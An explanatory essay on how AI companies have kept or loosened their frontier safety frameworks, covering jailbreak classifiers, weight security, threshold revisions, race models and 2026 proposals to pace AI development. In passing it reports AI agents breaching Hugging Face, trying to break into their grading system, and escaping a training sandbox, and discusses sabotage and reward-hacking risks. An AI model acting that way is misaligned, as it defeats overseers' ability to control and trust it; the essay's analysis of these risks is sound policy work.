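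The safeguards on use target universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that work across many dangerous questions. Anthropic reasoned that building a weapon takes prolonged, repeated help, so it did not try to block every isolated fact found in a textbook. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Slower, more accurate systems review conversations afterwards. Anthropic also runs a bug bounty, hires firms to watch criminal forums for new jailbreaks, and aims to retrain its classifiers within days or weeks of discovering one. Vetted customers with a legitimate need can get exemptions.

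To protect the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. The company also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because a model's weights are a very large file, such a limit slows a theft and gives staff a chance to notice it. Copying a one-terabyte file at 10 megabits a second, for example, would take more than nine days. Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary. It reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security, counting related roles, compared with the 5 to 10 per cent expected under the standard.

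The classifiers improved considerably once Anthropic had to run them on a commercial product. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for the original research version and the version the company had developed by January 2026.

| Measure | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
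| Universal jailbreaks found | One, through a bug bounty | None in more than 1,700 hours of testing |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of requests |
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | About 1% |

The two figures for resistance come from different kinds of test, so they do not show how much stronger the second generation is. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper, also uses a demanding definition of a universal jailbreak, under which an attack had to get answers to all eight target questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An attacker might need fewer answers than that. The fall in cost is easier to interpret. A company will be tempted to switch off a safeguard that adds almost a quarter to the cost of running a model, and Anthropic cut that added cost by a factor of about 24.

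Karnofsky credits the policy with much of Anthropic's resistance to jailbreaks. He says the written report on the safeguards also kept influencing decisions after the launch. When someone proposed exempting a customer or changing a classifier, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. He thinks the public goal did more than the threat of a pause, but Anthropic faced both, so we can't tell from this case alone. The pressure also did not lead to full coverage. For most of the following year, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors tested Anthropic's models.

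### OpenAI's High classifications

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. It was the first product that OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it activated the matching safeguards as a precaution.

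In both cases, reaching the threshold changed the protections around a model but did not prevent its launch. The companies had most of the safeguards ready, so keeping the promise took engineering work and extra computing and annoyed some customers, but did not require giving up a product. The most striking restriction on a release, Anthropic's decision to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, did not come from a written threshold.

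OpenAI's first High classification in cybersecurity led to more disagreement. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating in February 2026. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. At this level, OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged much later in the report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

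OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act on their own over long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, a safeguard that depends on an ability nobody can reliably measure may never come into force. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents five months later showed that misbehaviour during internal use was a practical concern.

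### How to tell a correction from a retreat

Companies have also rewritten their rules as their models approached the thresholds. A company may do this because it has found a mistake in the rule or because it no longer wants to keep its promise. Outsiders cannot observe the motive, but they can check when the rule changed, whether it became looser or stricter, who approved the change and what replaced the old rule.

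A company that loosens a rule just before the rule would restrict it deserves suspicion. But honest corrections also tend to come late, because people often find a rule's faults only when they first have to apply it. A change is more convincing if the company can point to evidence that would have persuaded it even with no launch approaching.

A series of changes is better evidence than a single one of whether a company is correcting its rules honestly. If the early rules were as likely to be too lax as too strict, honest corrections would go both ways, and six in a row would all loosen the rules only about one time in 64. But the early rules may have been deliberately cautious, and then honest corrections would mostly loosen them. Anthropic's changes went both ways at first. It tightened its rules in 2024 by taking on the burden of showing that a model was safe, and in March 2025 by adding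 a weapons threshold. Since May 2025, most of its changes to thresholds and required protections have loosened them, though it added a new category for sabotage by AI models. Several changes to reporting and oversight in the same period have made those rules stricter.

If someone with nothing to gain from a change approved it, that would be strong evidence that the change was a correction. No company has given an outsider that power over its framework. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list the changes, which at least lets outsiders examine the reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that some commitments at other companies also seem to have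 weakened without clear justification. It also finds that without such a list, outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening.

When a company decides that a rule is unworkable, the threat the rule addressed remains, so it matters what replaces the rule. If another measure addresses the same threat, the company has probably not just given up.

### Insiders and the missing ASL-4

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect eight days before the launch of Opus 4. It dropped "sophisticated" insiders from the people ASL-3 security had to stop. These are the employees best placed to steal a model, because they have access to the systems that process model weights or can request it for a limited time. A basic insider has no such access.

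Anthropic mainly argued that a shared jailbreak was more likely to cause harm than theft by an employee. It added that the dangers of automated AI research came mostly from a model sabotaging the company's work and did not depend on theft. These arguments are reasonable, but they were just as reasonable in October 2024, when Anthropic wrote the broader requirement, as in the week before the launch.

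Karnofsky's account suggests another reason for the change. He recalls that staff disagreed about how to read the standard, and some believed that even technically skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights. He thinks achieving this was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the less demanding reading even without its new limits on outgoing data. The edit therefore settled the disagreement in favour of a standard the company could meet by its launch date.

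The edit's timing and direction make it look like a retreat. The evidence on whether Anthropic replaced the protection it removed is more favorable, because requiring a second person's approval makes theft harder for the employees whom the edit excluded. Anthropic also recorded and explained the change. But if it had kept the old wording, it might have had to delay Opus 4, admit that it fell short or rely on interim measures, and the public would have learned more about its security from any of these than from a revised footnote.

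The same launch brought Anthropic to ASL-3, the point by which it had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the policy in force when Opus 4 launched did not publicly define ASL-4, even though Anthropic said it had ruled out the model's need for ASL-4 protection. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant.

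Anthropic's change log dates part of this later, to version 2.1, which took effect less than eight weeks before the launch. Anyone who read the log could have known this, but someone who remembered only the 2023 promise would have expected a definition. Without one, the company's statement that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 was hard to check.

### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research more often than any of its other thresholds. It has also had increasing difficulty showing that its models are below this threshold.

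| Version | What crosses the threshold | What Anthropic must then do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Upper level: it can dramatically accelerate effective scaling | At the lower level, make an "affirmative case" that it has identified and reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Pursue its Roadmap goals and report on the risk, with delays only in certain competitive situations |
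| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, but Anthropic specifies that it means progress in AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity | As in version 3.0 |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the overall pace of progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation and seems likely to rise further | As in version 3.0, with fuller disclosure of redactions |

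The lower level was the first that Anthropic found hard to rule out. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Anthropic still judged that the model was below the lower level, but wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that the model had reached it. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both that level and the affirmative case. GovAI notes that the single new threshold uses Anthropic's previous definition of the upper level.

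As a result, a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job but not double the pace of progress no longer crossed any threshold for automated research. Anthropic replaced the old requirement with the sabotage category and the Risk Reports. It now has to disclose more, and do so earlier, but no longer has to show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level before continuing.

The next two revisions were about how to measure acceleration. The threshold in version 3.0 could be read as a doubling of either AI progress or each researcher's productivity. Doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress, because computing power and other factors also limit it, so a model could cross the threshold on one reading and fall well short on the other. Version 3.1 specified that the threshold referred to progress. Anthropic's website describes this as a clarification that did not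 significantly change the substance, although the policy's own change log refers to "some substantive changes".

Version 3.4 dealt with a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its usual rate because new ideas were harder to find, but AI models doubled it back to normal. The models would then be responsible for half of all progress, but the overall pace would not change. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold. It wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, in which each generation of models speeds up the next, and it argues that a steady pace can be a sign that this has not begun. The argument is sound for that purpose, but such a company would depend heavily on its models for research, and a fault in them could spread to their successors whether or not progress was accelerating.

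Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to put into practice, and the problems it describes are real; outsiders had noticed them too. Still, its revisions since February 2026 have mostly ruled out readings under which a model would have crossed the threshold sooner. METR's central estimate in October was that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, and the threshold describes a doubling. Whether a model has crossed it could now depend on which earlier period the company uses for comparison and how much of the increase it attributes to automation.

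### xAI's limit on dishonesty

A numerical rule should be harder to reinterpret. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed to deploying models only if they lied less than half the time on the MASK honesty test. xAI (2025) published the framework containing this rule on 20 August 2025, after an incomplete draft in February. Gallagher reports that the August publication came six months after the deadline the company had accepted at Seoul.

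Six days later, xAI issued the model card for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. Gallagher gives its MASK result as 71.9 per cent, far above the limit. Drew's article in The Information, *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, also reported that the release violated the policy, according to company documents. Gallagher writes that xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

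xAI's own documents make this explanation hard to accept. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company acknowledges that people can use the model as a general-purpose chat model, and gives this as its reason for running most of the evaluations it had used for Grok 4. It concluded that the model presented a low risk of both malicious use and loss of control, partly because its dangerous abilities were weaker than Grok 4's. That might have been a good argument for a different rule. But xAI had not written an exception for weaker models, and it did not revise the framework before the release.

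Later models scored close to the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, an entry in the company's catalogue of models for customers, lists a dishonesty rate for Grok 4 Fast of 47 per cent when it reasons before answering, which is within the limit, and 63 per cent when it does not, which is over it. Gallagher reports 49 per cent for Grok 4.1 Thinking, also just within the limit.

The breach may not have made anyone less safe. A critical post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, and a limit that permits lying almost half the time is not strict. The case is better evidence about whether a company will follow its own rule, because xAI set aside a clear, recent and undemanding one within a week. xAI (2025) later issued a new framework, dated 31 December, which it says complies with California's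 new law on frontier AI.

### Late and missing reports

Companies have also been slow to publish test results, even though this burdens them much less than withholding a model. Fortune (2025) reported in July that xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety testing, despite having promised at Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a report existed. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, almost five weeks after the article.

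Google's case is less clear. On 12 February 2026, it released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

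A week after the release, Google introduced Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which would mean the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. That is plausible but not proven. A high score on abstract puzzles also doesn't show that a model has become more dangerous, and Google may well have tested it properly. In that case, the failure would be in disclosure, because for a week nobody outside the company could tell which model the published evaluations described.

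### Grading the promises and the conduct

Individual cases can give a distorted picture, because watchdogs look for failures and companies publicise successes. Three kinds of systematic study help correct for this by examining what the frameworks promise, what companies can show they have done, and whether companies that promised a framework published one.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. These scores partly reflect how young the field is, since the criteria come from industries with decades of experience.

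Comparing companies with one another avoids this objection. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median and 20 points more than Anthropic. The gap between the combined best practices and the median was widest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), at 75 per cent to 20. Companies could close much of that gap without any scientific advance. For instance, seven of the twelve got no credit for internal audit. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, and without such a statement it is difficult to show that a company has broken its promise.

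SaferAI's researchers assessed documents, so a company with careful staff but a vague framework would score badly. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of what companies had done. They divided the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on about three quarters of the items and settled the rest by discussion with colleagues.

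The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple, which joined a year after the first signatories, scored 13 per cent. The results for individual indicators show more clearly which promises companies keep.

| What the company could show it had done | Companies out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reported its model's capabilities | 16 |
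| Reported inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Shared information with other companies | 9 |
| Tested for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
| Shared non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Had a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Every company described what its model could do, which also helps to advertise the model. Far fewer could show that they had taken measures with no obvious commercial benefit. Protection of model weights was the weakest area, with eleven companies scoring zero and none scoring full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores they describe. Only Anthropic had a published insider programme, and it narrowed its insider requirement five months after the study's cut-off date.

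A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Some signatories hardly develop models and have few weights to protect. Other scores are too high. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, but many earned those points only because they made no models that generate them. The study also cannot show that the commitments caused anything, since there is no record of what the companies would have done without them.

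The Seoul commitments are the easiest to check because each signatory promised to publish a framework by February 2025. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release reprinted by Journal of Cyber Policy, reports that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept the promise by then. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

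That left eight of the twenty signatories without a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found the same number in November, and none of the three Chinese signatories it names, MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu AI, had published one. Nine months later, Zhipu AI temporarily withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. xAI, by contrast, had published a numerical limit and then released a model that exceeded it.

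## Whether one company can hold back alone

A company that wants to loosen a safety rule can usually cite a competitor as a reason. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. Developers face a collective-action problem. Everyone would be safer if all developers held back, but one that holds back alone makes the whole sacrifice and may not make the world much safer. The strength of the argument against pausing alone depends on how rivals react to a pause. There was little evidence about that until 2026, when the leading companies briefly slowed some of their own work and began calling for limits on every developer's work.

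### A calculation with two developers

Suppose two developers each have some chance of causing a catastrophe in a given period, *a* for the first and *b* for the second. If the two chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The figures in the table are illustrative. A careful developer starts with a risk of 2 per cent and its rival with 5 per cent. When the careful developer pauses, its risk falls to 0.5 per cent rather than zero because someone could still steal or misuse its existing models.

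| Situation | Careful developer | Rival | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 2% | 5% | 6.9% |
| The careful developer pauses and the rival carries on as before | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% |
| The careful developer pauses and the rival becomes somewhat more dangerous | 0.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| The careful developer pauses and the rival becomes much more dangerous | 0.5% | 8% | 8.5% |
| The careful developer pauses and the rival becomes more careful | 0.5% | 4% | 4.5% |
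| Both pause | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The pause does more harm than good once the rival's risk passes about 6.4 per cent, an increase of a little over a quarter. Nobody has measured how much one company's pause raises its rivals' risk, and people who accept this framing can still disagree about it. A rival might win the customers and researchers that the pausing company loses, and use them to build stronger models sooner. But it might also feel less rushed, or come under pressure to pause too.

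The answer also depends on which company pauses. If the careful developer had the 5 per cent risk and its rival the 2 per cent, the total would again be 6.9 per cent, but the rival's risk could more than triple before the pause raised the total. A company with the most capable models may well carry the larger risk, so the argument is a weaker excuse for a leader than for a company that adds little to the danger.

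Real developers' risks are not independent. Followers learn from a leader's published methods and sometimes steal its work, so a leader that pauses may slow them down too. That would make a pause more useful than the table suggests.

### What rivals want

The calculation takes the rival's reaction as given. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman tried to derive that reaction from a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

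Each team in the model chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

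Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to lower its safety level to win as long as *s* is at most *d*/*e*.

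With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If *e* is 0.4, the leader can maintain a level of 0.5, and if *e* is 0.2 or below, it can be completely safe. A company can therefore be more careful if it has a bigger lead or if its rivals would be less unhappy to lose. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

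The model has a single winner and no government, and it treats safety purely as a cost, so it cannot predict how dangerous the real competition is. But it supports Anthropic's decision to retain a promise to delay when the company is clearly ahead.

Holden Karnofsky disagrees with the common description of the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer shared restraint to a race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. When he defended Anthropic's new policy in February, he wrote that some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He did not name them, and he accepted that this could change. He also said he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked possible.

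The distinction matters because different rivals need different reasons to hold back.

| What the rival prefers | What would make it hold back |
|---|---|
| Shared restraint above all, though it fears being the only one to stop | Good evidence that others are holding back |
| Continuing while others stop, but shared restraint over a race (the prisoner's dilemma) | An agreement with checks and penalties |
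| A race, even over shared restraint | A law or some other outside pressure |

### From pausing to pacing

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on arms-control agreements for intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, the company thinks all the leading developers would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine, and said Dario Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

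Next, employees asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 1,134 people signed the letter in July.

"Pacing" was a careful choice of word. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, on how it differs from a pause. Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until the driver can turn the engine off. Another person Mowshowitz quotes liked the idea but did not know how to carry it out or measure the speed.

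In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a powerful AI might deceive people or escape their control. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

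Amodei gives two reasons for acting now: AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei's plan begins with giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which one company can do alone. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic promised to give this access whatever its rivals did. Amodei then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He notes that some useful agreements between companies would be legally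 difficult without government support. Competition law is probably one obstacle, since it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, which turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026) summarises them in *AI*. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally. A government body or licensed third party would test the models and could block training as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to observe a waiting period before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A company could not train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

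The waiting period, which Amodei suggests should last 60 to 90 days, is the most original part. If a new model lets researchers work *k* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *T* days loses them *T*(1 − 1/*k*) days of progress at the new speed, because they can keep working at the old speed in the meantime. If the new model makes research 10 per cent faster, they lose about eight days in a 90-day wait. If it makes research ten times faster, they lose 81. The rule would therefore slow research only a little in ordinary times but a lot when AI was rapidly improving itself, which is when Amodei wants companies to slow down.

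A waiting period also limits how often a model can help build its successor. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most four such cycles a year, and with a 60-day wait, at most six. However, someone would have to decide which models were much stronger and which research counted as building the next one. A company could train a series of slightly better models and argue that none was strong enough to trigger the wait.

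The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested a different rule, under which companies could use a model for AI research only after making it public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears this would create perverse incentives. A company in a hurry to automate its research would have a new reason to release a model early, even one that a capability gate ought to hold back.

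### What the companies held back

Anthropic has begun following a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though staff can still use it for safety and security work. This is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposes for the law, and it would allow up to 26 cycles a year.

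The company also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November until January at the earliest. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident caused the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

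Parekh reports that Anthropic is holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Parekh also reports that more than 100 technical staff, including some of the most senior people in capability research, are moving to safety and security work. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports part of this staff move as well. Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

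OpenAI says it held back too. In September, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. Constantin quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

These cases show that a leading company can slow down alone for some weeks and stay near the front. They are also some evidence against the fear that investors will punish any delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its plans, although one morning's price could reflect many other things. But Karnofsky objected to pauses that might last for years, and nothing the companies did in 2026 tests that objection. Outsiders also can't check what either company's schedule would have been without the delay.

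### A shared limit on capability

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits for every frontier developer. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they describe competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power, but they also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

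Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, but, as Constantin points out, their proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on their essay, reads it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal so far, but a company that wanted to agree on limits with its rivals could hardly announce the details alone.

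OpenAI had suggested a measure a week earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's perplexity scores and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set common safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability for each possible next token. If it gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is:

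perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of those probabilities is 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

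Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. The change looks small partly because OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code, where many tokens are easy to guess and the remaining errors are the difficult ones.

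Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to go beyond a first limit until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. The measure is practical for this because it gives a single number soon after pretraining, before the model becomes a product, and takes account of better algorithms as well as more computing power. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, so a limit on computing power at that level would have missed them.

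Two people at METR welcomed OpenAI's disclosure of perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who calls perplexity a natural basis for limits in many schemes for pacing AI. But he also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observes that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Developers could therefore agree on a perplexity limit without knowing what a model at that limit could do.

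### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic replied on 4 December through Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His first objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for outputs that score well, which can make it far more capable without changing that loss. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability.

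| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so such a limit could have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

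Kaplan also warns that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the resulting model, for example by leaving some material out of pretraining and teaching it to the model afterwards. Companies can manipulate broader tests of ability too, but he thinks that would cost them more.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that if a rule limits only pretraining, companies will do more reinforcement learning instead, which he says may be more dangerous. Rewarding a model for high scores can teach it to get them by cheating, and Amodei notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to break into the system that graded them. Mowshowitz shares this concern, though he thinks Kaplan relies too much on Anthropic's own measurements of alignment.

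The companies' numbers are also not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code and divides text into tokens in its own way. In the example above, the model gave the whole passage a probability of 1/64. If another company's system divided the same passage into two tokens, a model that gave it the same probability would have a perplexity of 8 instead of 4. Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of the two companies' curves. An outside body could solve this by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character instead of per token, but it would need access to models that companies have not released.

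Pachocki had already suggested combining loss with other measurements, so his position is close to Kaplan's. Kaplan would add a measure of capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants auditors inside the companies to check the figures. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks.

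### Who should set the pace

Some critics distrust any plan from the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that all his September proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they hindered it. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

Karpf is particularly doubtful about evaluators inside the companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose large fines. Karpf expects an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk to apply for a job at the company. If the company's backers pay a matching salary, he argues, the evaluator is no longer independent. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen,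 which audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

The November essay partly answers Karpf's criticism, because Amodei now asks for legally required testing by a body that could block training. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Anthropic's voluntary steps are still open to the criticism, since the company can end its experiments at any time.

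In his September essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic's support for regulation has also brought accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control. The charge is more plausible for some parts of his November plan than for others. Audits have fixed costs that a rich company can bear more easily than a small one, although the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier. A waiting period, by contrast, would hurt a leader that wanted to use its newest model to get further ahead, and would give followers time to catch up. The leader would also lose its advantage under a rule that stopped every company at the same level of capability.

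Others find the plans too weak. Amodei hopes for what he calls a race to the top, in which responsible companies attract better staff and competitors copy their practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If the rival in the two-developer calculation copied such practices, its risk would fall.

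Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's lead encourages competitors to copy its safety practices, but also to build superintelligence as fast as it does. He considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the spread of its practices justifies the added speed. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company in second place can still set an example, though less powerfully. Amodei's case for staying ahead therefore depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling behind, and he offers only anecdotes about that.

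### What rivals' support changes

Several competitors quickly backed Amodei's September call for a slower pace. Parekh lists Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, disagreed.

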